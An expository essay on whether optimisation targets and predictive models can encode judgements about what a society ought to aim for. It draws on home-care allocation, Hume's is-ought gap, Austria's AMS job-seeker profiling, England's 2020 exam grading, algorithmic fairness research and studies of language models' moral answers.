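# Can optimisation targets capture judgements about what a society should aim for?

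## Targets, efficiency, and the gap between "is" and "ought"

An optimisation target, or objective function, is the quantity that designers set a system to maximise or minimise, such as the travel time of a fleet of vans or the number of hospital admissions in a district. Optimisation gained prominence during the Second World War, when American and Soviet mathematicians and economists began to look for the best large-scale policies under limited budgets, for anything from wood production to the allocation of air forces (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, 2023). Public bodies now use the same mathematics, often with software that predicts individual outcomes, to decide who receives help, where money goes and how services run.

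Whether such a quantity can capture a judgement about what a society should aim for depends on what goes into it. Suppose a council can pay for 100 home-care visits a week, and 150 people have each applied for one weekly visit. Fifty of them will get no visit.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

An optimisation problem has three parts. The decision variable is whatever the decision-maker can set. The target is the number that scores each possible setting. A constraint is a condition that any permitted decision must meet, whatever it does to the target. In the standard notation that Laufer and colleagues use, the task is to maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0, where x is the decision, f is the target, and g and h express the constraints. For the council, x is a list of 150 entries, one per applicant, each of them 1 (a visit) or 0 (none). If b₁ stands for the good that a visit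 would do the first applicant, b₂ the second, and so on, the council's problem reads:

maximise b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₅₀x₁₅₀
subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₅₀ ≤ 100

A computer can solve this instantly by sorting the applicants by b and taking the top hundred, so all the difficulty lies in what the letters stand for.

The council could define b as hospital admissions avoided, hours of loneliness relieved, or respite for a daughter who has given up work, and each definition puts different people in the top hundred. Laufer and colleagues argue that writing down a target involves value judgements from the start, both in what it includes and in what it leaves out. When there are several goals, someone also has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for more of another.

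In home-care scheduling, which allotment of carers counts as optimal depends on the formula used. *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (Kieu, Do and To, 2026) starts from a published formula that adds up how well carers match their tasks and subtracts penalties for overtime and for sending several different carers to the same patient. It replaces the sum with a strict order of priorities: first as few changes of carer as possible, then as little overtime, and only then the best match. The two targets were compared on 48 computer-generated cases, with the same patients, carers and limits on hours. The new target improved both continuity and overtime in 42 cases, and worsened the match in all 48, by a median of 6.3 per cent. Each allotment is optimal by its own target. In 36 cases, every allotment that the older formula counts as optimal does worse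 on both continuity and overtime, so the choice among ties does not explain the difference. Because the cases are synthetic, they cannot show how real patients would fare.

Choosing the decision variable also involves value judgements, though they are harder to notice. The council's x covers only who gets a visit, not whether two half-hour visits would do more good than one full hour, whether the council should pay for 120 visits, or whether anyone should look for frail people who never applied. The method compares the listed options but, as Laufer and colleagues point out, does not address who controls the decision or whether they should. Their example is a regulatory fine, which a model may reduce to a single dollar figure even though real fines result from complex bureaucratic and deliberative processes.

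The limit of 100 visits is a fact for the person drawing up the rota, but it results from a budget vote by the council. Some constraints describe the physical world, such as the rule in Kieu and colleagues' model that no carer can be in two homes at once. The model's constraints also include a limit on each carer's overtime, which is a policy about how to treat staff. A constraint can also express an ethical rule directly, such as a minimum number of visits for every village.

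Choosing these three parts is the modelling stage of what Laufer and colleagues call the life cycle of an optimisation. Measurement then links the letters to real data. The council might get b from a form with twelve questions, in which case anything the form omits is left out of the problem. Similarly, a transit model may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. Computing comes next, and often solves an altered version of the problem. Software may allow fractions of a visit to make the problem easier to solve (a relaxation), or return an answer provably within some factor of the best one (an approximation). The council needs neither for 150 applicants, but large routing problems often require such methods.

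The word "optimal" can mislead in application, the step from "this is the solution" to "do this", because any decision is the optimal solution to some problem. If the council's problem were to minimise the total instead of maximising it, the optimal solution would send no carers to anyone, since every visit that does some good would raise the total. If the council set b at 1 for a hundred friends of the mayor and at 0 for everyone else, the optimal solution would give the visits to the mayor's friends.

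### Predicting and deciding

In practice the council might take b from a predictive system, software that estimates an unknown outcome from past data. Training such a system is also an optimisation, with its own target. The textbook method, ordinary least squares, picks the line that minimises the sum of squared gaps between predicted and recorded values. This target depends on how accurately the line predicts outcomes, and includes no term for what anyone should do about them.

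Suppose the system correctly estimates that Mr Hall has a 40 per cent chance of going into hospital this winter and Mrs Reid a 20 per cent chance. If the council ranks people by risk, Mr Hall gets the weekly visit. But his risk comes from a failing heart, and the visit would lower it only to 39 per cent. Mrs Reid keeps missing her tablets, and a visit would lower her risk to 8 per cent. A council that wants fewer admissions should therefore choose Mrs Reid, while one that puts the sickest first should still choose Mr Hall. Better data could correct a mistake about either person's risk or the effect of a visit, but it would not settle which council has the right aim.

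Laufer and colleagues observe that practitioners often turn predictions into decisions without considering the effects of those decisions. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) lists studies that credit prediction with better targeting of limited resources, as well as studies that object to it on normative grounds or doubt that any method can predict much about the course of a life.

### Efficiency and welfare

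A council that adopts such a system will probably say that it makes home care more efficient, but "efficient" has at least two meanings. Operational efficiency means producing a given output with less time, money or labour. Health economists usually call this "productive" or "technical" efficiency. Allocative efficiency concerns who gets the output. An allocation is efficient in this sense when no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off or, on a looser test, when no change would bring gains larger than losses. Welfare is a separate concept, meaning how well people's lives go, on whichever account of a good life is in use.

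The three can identify different people. Suppose the applicants fall into three groups of fifty. The town tenants are poor, live alone and are close to one another. The suburban applicants have family nearby. The villagers are comfortably off but a long drive away.

| Group | Travel per visit | Most that each would pay for a visit | Gain in welfare from a visit (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town tenants | 5 minutes | £10 | 6 |
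| Suburban applicants | 10 minutes | £20 | 2 |
| Villagers | 30 minutes | £40 | 4 |

With 100 visits, the council can serve two groups in full. The most operationally efficient choice is the town and the suburb, which together require 12.5 hours of travel a week, compared with at least 29 hours for any pair that includes the villages. This saving would matter to a real service. *A Decision Support System for daily scheduling and routing of home healthcare* (2024) cites a 2014 finding that home carers in Norway spent 22 per cent of their time in vehicles. Scheduling software commonly aims to minimise travel time.

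On the looser test, allocative efficiency is highest when the visits go to the suburb and the villages. *The No-Destination Ship of Priority-Setting in Healthcare* gives the usual form of that test, which is that the winners must gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A villager who values a visit at £40 could buy it from a tenant who values it at £10. The hundred visits are worth £3,000 to the people who receive them under this allotment, against £2,500 and £1,500 under the alternatives, and it stays ahead even after the council pays carers £15 an hour for the extra driving. Total welfare, counting each person's gain equally, is highest when the visits go to the town and the villages, at 500 points against 400 and 300. The villagers outbid the tenants because they have more money, although a visit does less for them.

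Some uses of the term "efficiency" hide the difference. In *Efficiency in health care*, Wagner, Hoomans and colleagues (2025) define allocative efficiency as the distribution of resources that best achieves society's goals, which builds welfare into the term, but they clearly distinguish it from productive efficiency. They argue that customers make the two coincide in a perfectly competitive market, where a restaurant that cheaply produces food nobody wants soon closes. Health care lacks that pressure. Many American hospitals keep adding intensive-care beds, although patients who do not need life-sustaining treatment occupy up to half of them. A hospital can run such beds at the lowest possible cost even when they are not the best use of society's resources.

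Most research on the subject concerns efficiency in the narrower sense. *Definition and understanding of "efficiency" in healthcare provision research* (Lötscher-Stamm and Lenzin, 2024) reviewed 389 studies and found that 77 per cent of the uses of "efficiency" had no explicit definition and 99 per cent took it in the productive sense. Only 30 per cent of the studies included the quality or results of care in the measurement. So a claim that software has made a care service more efficient is most likely about something like the travel column of the table.

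### Hume's gap and the bridge premise

The table can't settle which column the council ought to follow, and neither could a longer one. David Hume gave the classic statement of this problem in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He remarked that every moral writer he had read began with statements joined by "is" and then, without notice, moved to statements joined by "ought". He wanted an explanation of "how this new relation can be a deduction from others". Shortly before, he had asked readers to examine a wilful murder. He argued that they would find passions, motives and acts, but no further fact that is the wrongness, until they looked into themselves and found a feeling of disapproval.

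In the dominant twentieth-century reading of Hume's passage, no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, defends a version of this claim but shows that it is modest. It applies a general rule of logic, that a valid argument can't reach a substantive conclusion about something its premises never mention. Nobody can derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, but that is no reason to doubt that there are facts about hedgehogs. The gap between "is" and "ought" therefore doesn't prove that moral claims are mere feeling or that they can't be known.

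Nor does it make facts irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some interpreters take Hume to allow that a person who already has moral concepts can reach moral conclusions from facts about how traits of character affect observers, and they note that he often argues this way himself. What the step requires is a bridge premise, a normative assumption that joins the facts to the "ought". For the council the full argument might run:

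1. A weekly visit would lower Mrs Reid's risk of a hospital admission by 12 percentage points, more than it would for any other applicant.
2. The council ought to give visits to the people whose risk of admission they lower most.
3. So the council ought to give Mrs Reid a visit.

The first line is an empirical claim, and if it is false the argument fails. The second line is the bridge premise. If we replace it with "the sickest come first", the same facts support a visit for Mr Hall.

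Some philosophers dispute the gap. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, Searle (1964) started from the fact that Jones said "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars" and concluded that Jones ought to pay. He reasoned that promising, by definition, means taking on an obligation. Pigden replies that this shows only what Jones ought to do by the rules of promising, just as the rules of duelling once obliged a gentleman to accept a challenge. In Pigden's view, whether anyone morally ought to follow such rules remains open.

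The gap between "is" and "ought" affects systems that learn from data, because records of what people chose, ranked or corrected are descriptive, however many there are. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that such records leave open what people ought to have chosen. The council's files might show that officers gave more visits to applicants whose relatives telephoned, but not whether the officers took the calls as a sign of need or gave in to whoever rang most often.

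A designer could try to close the gap with a general bridge premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects this because people regularly behave in ways that no machine should copy. Designers would also have to choose whose behaviour to include, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks whether to include everyone or exclude people who are manifestly unethical. A more careful designer would openly assume a moral framework, for instance that the council should maximise total welfare, and use data only to estimate the numbers inside it. *The Specification Trap* objects that this moves the gap without closing it. That is correct, but it matters less for some premises than for others. Hardly anyone would contest the normative premise that fewer falls are better than more, but people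 do contest whether a visit should go to a poor tenant or to a villager who values it at four times the price, and no estimate of welfare gains can show that total welfare is the right thing to count.

This raises three questions for anyone who wants to govern by target. The first is whether a system with access to decades of council decisions, surveys and complaints could derive the "ought" from that data, by finding the bridge premise that the society holds or the one it should hold. The second is whether a target can capture a judgement about social goals once people have made it. Councillors who agree that visits should go where they most relieve loneliness still have to quantify loneliness and weigh it against falls and the carers' hours. The third concerns pace and cost. Even with a good target, a system that fills all 100 places overnight may serve the council's purpose worse than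 a slower procedure in which a nurse visits first and an applicant can object.

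## What a predictor learns from society as it is

A system trained on a council's files can become good at predicting who will fall ill or lose a job. The training target determines whether the same training could also reveal what the council ought to do about it. The most common target, squared error, is lowest when the system predicts for each person the average outcome of everyone with the same recorded features.

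### The average that minimises squared error

Take ten job applicants whose records are identical in every field. Employers hired four of them. If a hire counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the system must give all ten the same score c, because nothing in the records tells them apart. Each hire adds (1 − c)² to the total error and each rejection adds c², which makes

4(1 − c)² + 6c² = 10c² − 8c + 4

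A score of 0.6 gives a total of 2.8, a score of 0.5 gives 2.5, and a score of 0.4 gives 2.4. Below 0.4 the total rises again. The slope of the total, 20c − 8, is zero when c is 0.4, the share of the ten whom employers hired. For outcomes of any size, such as incomes or days in hospital, the slope of Σ(yᵢ − c)² is −2Σ(yᵢ − c), which is zero only when c is the mean of the outcomes.

A real system scores many kinds of people at once. Write Y for the outcome, f(X) for the score that a person with features X receives, and m(X) for the true average outcome among people with those features. The expected squared error then splits in two:

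E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

The cross term drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero within each set of people who share the same features. The first term on the right is the variation among people with the same features, which no choice of f can reduce. The second term is zero only if f equals m for everyone. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, minimises a different error, but it gives the same average if it has enough data and a flexible enough formula.

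The average outcome a predictor learns depends on the employers, schools and laws in place when the data were produced. Suppose two groups of applicants are equal in size and skill, and employers hire 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B because they discriminate against B. The most accurate model scores the groups 0.6 and 0.4, with an average squared error of 0.24. Scoring everyone 0.5 raises the error to 0.25, and scoring everyone 0.6 raises it to 0.26. A model that scores equally skilled people equally therefore has a higher error than one that reproduces the employers' discrimination.

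More data does not help, because it only brings the estimated hiring rate for group B closer to 40 per cent. The standard error of the estimate is about five percentage points with 100 records from the group, half a point with 10,000, and a twentieth of a point with a million.

Deleting the column that records the group does not help much either. The model would then score everyone 0.5 only if nothing else in the data differed between the groups. Usually a postcode, a school or a first name does, and the scores move back towards 0.6 and 0.4. Even 0.5 may not be the right score. If the number of jobs is fixed, fair hiring would give each group 50 per cent. If employers were leaving posts empty rather than hire from group B, fair hiring might give both groups 60 per cent. We cannot tell from the records which figure is right, because they contain no period of fair hiring.

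How to use the scores is also an open question. A firm that interviews the top scorers will reproduce the discrimination, while an agency will use the same scores to counter it if it offers training to the lowest scorers. Developers could instead train a system on what people say ought to happen, as they do to some extent with language models, but it would still be predicting what people say.

### Austria's job-seeker model

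From 2016 the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, developed a system to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), lists the system's ten inputs: age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, career so far, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell with the AMS. The inputs did not include motivation, addiction, debt or housing.

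Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed the system from official documents. It forecast each person's chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and of at least 180 days within two years. It had 96 models, one for each combination of forecast, population and point in a case. There were twelve such points and four populations, divided mainly by how complete a person's work record was. The system used the forecasts to place each person in one of three groups.

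| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A, high chances | Above 66% on the seven-month forecast | Fewer programmes, since these people would probably find work anyway |
| B, middling chances | Everyone else | Most of the spending on training and other programmes |
| C, low chances | Below 25% on the two-year forecast | Fewer programmes, and supervision by an outside body |

PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account of a later court case, describes a milder plan. People in group C would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures and lost only the expensive specialist training.

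The AMS justified the division by saying that, in its experience, costly programmes did little for the job chances of groups A and C. The model did not estimate the effect of help, and neither did the council's ranking of applicants by risk, so the AMS applied a rule to whole groups instead. The value judgement that money should go where it produces the most employment came from the agency's managers and the government's labour-market policy.

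Most of the public anger concerned two coefficients. In the illustrative formula that the AMS published in 2018, being a woman lowers the score by 0.14, and having care duties, which counted only for women, lowers it by a further 0.15. The formula adds up these numbers before converting the sum into a probability, so the effect depends on where a person starts. If a man has a 69 per cent chance of finding work, an otherwise identical woman has a 66 per cent chance, or about 62 per cent if she has care duties. Even 66 per cent is just under the cut-off, which puts her in group B instead of group A and gives her more support. Near the lower cut-off, the same 0.14 would lower a woman's chance from 27 per cent to 24 per cent, which would move her into group C and reduce her support.

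The head of the AMS defended counting care duties only for women by saying that the data showed a minimal effect on men's prospects. More generally, the agency answered charges of discrimination by saying that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is a sound defence of a forecast. If employers do avoid mothers, an accurate model must give mothers lower scores. Allhutter and colleagues reply that the model only approximates the labour market, through data, attributes and time spans that somebody chose. Austria's ombudsman board criticised the agency for not explaining why it had chosen time spans of seven months and two years. The larger weakness is that the defence concerns only whether the scores are right. An agency could accept every score and still decide that people whom employers treat unfairly should get training first.

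The model may also have described reality poorly. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults from published coefficients and applied it to survey and administrative data on 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. It misclassified about a third of the job seekers in the test data. Only half of those it placed in the high-chance group found work, compared with 73 per cent in the agency's documentation. Based on the reported error rates, about a third of the test group found work, so a rule that predicted that nobody would find work would have been right about as often as the model.

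The same test complicates the charge that the system would take support away from women. Among people who found no work, the model wrongly placed women in the high-chance group 19 percentage points more often than men. These women would have lost help because the model overestimated their chances. The result comes from about 200 young people in one city, none of whom the agency would have put in group C, so it can't show what would have happened to a 50-year-old mother in Carinthia. But it does show that the sign of one coefficient isn't enough to tell who gains and who loses.

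Austria's data protection authority banned the system on 16 August 2020, with effect from 1 January 2021, the day the AMS planned to make it compulsory for advisers. The authority held that no law clearly authorised this kind of profiling, and that advisers might in some cases rely on the score alone. A federal court lifted the ban in December 2020, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that decision in December 2023. On 1 September 2025, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the federal court again found for the AMS because advisers were fully free to override the score, and it left the authority only an extraordinary appeal. The ruling had little practical effect because the ban had forced the AMS to delete everything it had built, at a cost of about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out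 a revival, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports. The litigation was about whether data protection law allowed the processing and whether a person or a machine took the decision, so it did not settle whether the three groups were a just way to share out help.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

If the AMS had introduced the system nationally, its decisions would have entered its data. Allhutter and colleagues feared a loop in which people from groups that already do badly in the labour market would be placed in group C more often and get less support. Fewer of them would then find work, and the next version of the model would give people like them even lower scores.

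Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt named the general phenomenon performative prediction in a 2020 paper of that title. Ordinary training assumes that outcomes come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, people act on the model's scores, so the distribution depends on the model in use, θ, and is written D(θ). They call a model performatively stable if, on the data that results from its use, no other model has a lower error. Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives back the same model, so a routine accuracy check shows nothing to correct.

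Suppose that 30 per cent of a group of job seekers find work if they take a course and 22 per cent if they do not, and that an agency offers the course only to people whom a model scores at 25 per cent or higher. If the model starts by scoring the group at 24 per cent, nobody gets the course, 22 per cent find work, and the prediction looks almost right. Retraining then lowers the score to 22 per cent. If the model had started at 28 per cent, everyone would have got the course, 30 per cent would have found work, and the score would have settled at 30. Both final scores are stable and pass any test of accuracy. With the lower score, the eight extra jobs per hundred people that the course would produce never appear as an error, because nobody takes the course and the higher employment rate is never observed.

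Squared error is lower for the worse result. When the score is correct, the average squared error is 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17, without the course, and 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, with it, because outcomes are easier to predict when a larger majority fails. A designer who accounted for the model's influence on the world and still minimised error would therefore choose the version in which fewer people find work.

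Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. Once the council sends Mrs Reid a carer, her risk of a hospital admission falls. In next year's data, people like her seem to be at low risk, so the original forecast looks too high. If the model were retrained on that data without a record of the visits, the council would withdraw her carer. So a model may look accurate because people acted on a bad forecast, or inaccurate because they acted well on a good one. To tell these cases apart, an agency has to find out what happens to similar people with and without help, for instance by offering courses at random to people near the cut-off.

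Records of that kind are scarce. Achterhold and colleagues studied young people in Vienna to whom caseworkers were already assigning courses, and 28 per cent of the group had entered an AMS-funded programme in the previous four years. The study could not isolate the effect of any support participants received between its two interviews.

In Austria the loop remained a prediction. Allhutter and colleagues note that advisers could have departed from the scores, and that under-25s were to keep full support whatever their group. Equal funding for men and women might also have weakened the effect, but the AMS had recently dropped that policy.

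### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used a prediction in place of a judgement about each pupil. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, but pupils still needed A-level grades because most university places depend on them. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they believed each pupil would have achieved and a ranking of the class.

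For larger classes, Ofqual's model set the teachers' grades aside and kept only the ranking. It worked out what share of the class should get each grade with a formula that simplifies to

C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in that subject over the previous three years. The share that national data would predict for this year's class from its earlier exam results is q, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous classes. The proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find is r. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's past pupils got an A in chemistry, and the formula adds five percentage points because this year's twenty pupils had better earlier results. Then 15 per cent of the class, or three pupils, get an A. The pupil ranked fourth gets a B, however good her work was. Finally, Ofqual moved the grade boundaries to keep national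 results close to those of earlier years.

Small classes needed different treatment because three years of results from a class of four give an unreliable average. Where a school had five or fewer entries in a subject, students received the grades their teachers had given. Between five and fifteen entries, the model gave the teachers' grades partial weight. The statistical reason was good, but teachers' grades were on average more generous than the model's, and independent (fee-paying) schools have more small classes. By Ofqual's figures, the share of A and A* grades rose that year by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

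Ofqual released the results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades and raised about 2 per cent. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and gave each pupil the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. The final share of A and A* grades in England was about 38 per cent, up from about 25 per cent the year before.

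That jump is the best argument for what Ofqual tried to do. Universities and employers compare pupils across years, and the teachers' grades taken together were too high to be believable as forecasts of exam results. The model's grades described the nation's pupils more accurately. The problem was giving an individual the average for her school. A school's record helps predict the grade of a pupil about whom nothing else is known, but a grade certifies what the pupil herself has learned, and that does not include her school's results from 2017 to 2019.

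### What we want to know, what we observe and what we decide

The computer science paper *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) helps to locate the mistake by distinguishing three "spaces", each a set of points with a measure of the distance between them. The construct space holds the qualities on which a decision-maker would ideally base the decision, such as a pupil's knowledge of chemistry, which nobody can see directly. The observed space holds what the decision-maker can record, such as test scores and a teacher's ranking. The decision space holds the results, such as grades or offers of a place. Software maps the observed space to the decision space, but Friedler and colleagues define a procedure as fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive decisions that are close together in the decision space.

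No one can inspect the construct space, so a claim of fairness needs an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two competing assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that distances in the observed space almost exactly match those in the construct space. If this holds, a tool that treats people with similar records similarly is fair. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups as a whole barely differ in the construct space, so a large gap between their records comes from how those records are produced. On this assumption, a tool avoids discrimination by giving each group a similar spread of decisions.

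Hiring records alone can't show which assumption is correct. In the earlier example, employers hired 60 per cent of applicants from group A and 40 per cent from group B. Without a trustworthy measure of skill, the records would look the same in either of two cases. In the first, 60 in every 100 applicants from each group are qualified, and employers turn away 20 qualified people from group B. In the second, 60 are qualified in group A and 40 in group B, and employers hire exactly those people. Treating people according to their records passes the discrimination on in the first case. In the second, a tool that equalised the hiring rates would have to reject qualified people from group A or take unqualified ones from group B. Friedler and colleagues argue more generally that if the groups really do differ, equalising their results discriminates against the group that performs better.

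Outside evidence can help in choosing between the assumptions. They cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, work differently for African-American candidates, which counts against taking those scores at face value. But "we're all equal" can also be read in a way that no such evidence could refute. Even if groups differ in achievement today, a college may decide to ignore the difference because it results from things applicants couldn't control, such as the quality of their neighbourhood school. The assumption is then a bridge premise about what people should be held responsible for.

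One of their theorems shows that, even with perfect records, decisions made in discrete steps, such as yes or no, will always treat some pair of nearly identical people differently. The Austrian cut-off at 66 per cent separates a job seeker at 65 per cent from one at 67. Tapering support off as chances rose would avoid this, but a place on a course is hard to divide.

### Closing the distance to an ideal world

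If the records reflect an unjust society, a designer might describe a just one and train the model to close the gap. Much technical work on fairness takes roughly this approach. Researchers state an ideal, such as equal rates of favourable decisions for men and women, measure the departure from it, and add a constraint that keeps the departure small. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls treated departure from perfect justice as the measure of existing injustice. Political philosophers call this kind of reasoning ideal theory. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue that applying it this simply can mislead.

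They also argue that equal gaps can have different causes. At American universities, the gaps between white and East Asian students and between white and black students both violate parity. Past and present discrimination explains why black students are under-represented, whereas East Asian students are over-represented despite discrimination. A constraint that measures only the size of a gap requires the same correction in both cases.

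Closing the gap can also do harm. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment on real admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The method had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their sex in its decisions. It did so by favouring applicants with other features typical of women, such as an interest in human-computer interaction, and marking down those with features typical of men, such as an interest in machine learning. This disadvantaged women applying in machine learning, where they were scarcest. Admission rates were equal overall, but women had a reason to avoid the fields where they were already few.

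The job-seeker example has the same problem. Suppose an agency trains everyone who scores below 0.5. People in group B score 0.4 and qualify, while equally skilled people in the other group score 0.6. If a reformer who objects to this gap sets both scores to 0.6, employers will still reject people from group B, who will no longer get training.

Fazelpour and Lipton also point out that an ideal does not determine who is responsible for acting. When unequal schooling leads to unequal hiring, an employer cannot tell from the size of the gap how much of it to correct. Several theorems show that a decision-maker usually cannot satisfy all the common statistical definitions of fairness at once. Fazelpour and Lipton take this to mean that one agent, who controls only its own predictions, cannot undo the effects of everyone else's conduct, and not that fairness is impossible, as some readers have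 concluded. Comparisons between groups also miss some wrongs. For example, a judge who refuses parole to every prisoner treats all groups alike but still wrongs many prisoners.

Ideals still have a role in Fazelpour and Lipton's approach. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they would start from a specific complaint, look for its causes and for the people in a position to change them, and treat an ideal as a hypothesis about what would help, to be revised if it fails. A designer needs to do much more for this than add a constraint, because it requires causal knowledge that is often missing or disputed. Fazelpour and Lipton accept that gathering this knowledge involves value judgements of its own. But the Austrian and English cases suggest that a designer who skips this work will still act on a view about causes and responsibilities, without having examined it.

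### Accurate description as diagnosis

A model that accurately reproduces an injustice can also be evidence of it. If equally skilled groups receive scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the difference measures the discrimination, and a more accurate model measures it better. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue that computing can help diagnose social problems, and that this is useful to people who want to change society, including those who think that adjusting algorithms does not address the real problems.

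Their examples come mostly from tests of commercial systems. Latanya Sweeney showed that searches for first names common among African-Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that several facial analysis products performed much worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improvements to their products, and further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict facial recognition. In Austria, the agency's own formula accidentally served a similar purpose when it set off a national argument by putting a number on the disadvantage of being a woman in the labour market.

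The coefficient of −0.14 compares women with men who are the same on the other inputs, and those inputs are crude. Education had just three levels, according to PPC Land. Some of the 0.14 could reflect differences between men and women that the form didn't record, and some discrimination could be hidden in other inputs, such as a career that employers had already cut short. Reading a coefficient as a measure of discrimination therefore requires the "what you see is what you get" assumption, just as calling a decision fair does.

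Abebe and colleagues add three cautions. People who know they will be judged by a measure start to work towards it. American regulators introduced the four-fifths rule as a rough test for hiring discrimination: a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 per cent of another's may indicate discrimination. Some employers now aim for 80 per cent and examine their hiring no further. Owners of private systems can also deny researchers access. Finally, diagnosing a social problem does not solve it. The extent of homelessness and mass incarceration in the United States is well known, but the will or the agreement to act is missing.

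A diagnosis also depends on which data it draws on. Nearly all the inputs to the Austrian model described the job seeker, so it could link poor prospects only to her or her region. Allhutter and colleagues point out that the law also allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit and hire, and that the agency used none of it in the model. With that data, similar statistics might have shown which employers were turning down carers whom their competitors hired.

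## Whether language models separate what people do from what they ought to do

The Austrian and English systems worked mainly from records of outcomes, such as jobs found and grades achieved. A large language model (LLM), software trained to predict the next word of a text, also learns from sermons, court judgments, advice columns and political arguments. These texts often state what people ought to do, so a council might be able to use a language model to find out what is right as well as what is usual.

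For a language model to supply judgements about what a society should aim for, it would have to represent the difference between "is" and "ought", so that a question about usual conduct gets a different answer from a question about right conduct. Someone would also have to be justified in accepting its answers about "ought". Experiments can test directly whether a model represents the difference, but whether accepting its answers is justified depends partly on the nature of moral claims.

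### Three questions about reporting a crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses a dilemma in which someone witnesses an offence by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The offences were assault, burglary and fraud, each at four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranged from padding an expense claim by $20 to padding a department's budget by $20,000. Each prompt ended with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the offence, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?" The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,296 prompts, with several wordings of each case.

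Models had to answer yes or no and give a reason. When the question was whether reporting is right, the median share of yes answers was above 0.9 for every model. When it was whether people report, the share averaged about 0.5 and fell as the witness's relationship to the culprit became closer. The models' answers about their own conduct were in line with their answers about what is right. In a case where the witness's best friend had broken into a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that loyalty stops people from doing it.

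So the models answer the two kinds of question differently, but it is much less clear how well they predict conduct. A share of 0.5 means that the answer was yes for half of the prompts, not that the model expects half of all witnesses to report. If 55 per cent of witnesses would report in every case, a perfect forecaster who took "people" to mean "most people" would answer yes every time, which gives a share of 1.

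The study also did not compare the forecasts with what witnesses do. For its human comparison, four annotators judged whether each of 80 cases should be reported, which is a question about "ought". All four agreed in only 61 per cent of cases. The forecasts do match earlier research in one respect, which is that witnesses report serious crimes more often and people close to them less often. But the forecast rates can't all be right, because the share of yes answers to "Do people report it?" ranged from 11 to 78 per cent among four versions of OLMo, an open model. The dilemma also has a fairly clear expected answer, since the culprit has committed an offence, so models might agree less about who should get a home-care visit.

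A model that answers differently about what people do and what they ought to do need not use separate internal machinery for each. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in 14 models. The heads it identified as important for moral content carried only about a fifth more of the effect when a pair of sentences judged someone's conduct than when one version was better but nobody's conduct was at issue. Only six of the models responded less strongly to the moral pairs with these heads removed than with any random set removed.

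### Answers that drift towards an ideal

The whistleblower prompts specified whether they were about what is right or what is usual. Many practical requests do not, and the model's answer can then mix the two. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, tested this with an invented hobby called "glubbing". They gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of 100 imaginary people, along with a grade from A+ to D− for each person. The hours were drawn from a bell curve with an average of 45, and the prompt did not say whether they were daily or weekly. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for a sample number of glubbing hours, running each version of the prompt a hundred times, and separately asked for the average.

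| Who got the best grades | Average that GPT-4 reported | Mean of the samples it gave |
|---|---|---|
| People with long hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| People with short hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| People near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4's samples shifted towards the hours with good grades, even though grades were not mentioned in the request. GPT-4 reported the average correctly each time, so poor arithmetic does not explain the shift. The samples shifted by 8.5 hours downwards but by less than two hours upwards, so adding a fixed amount would not correct them.

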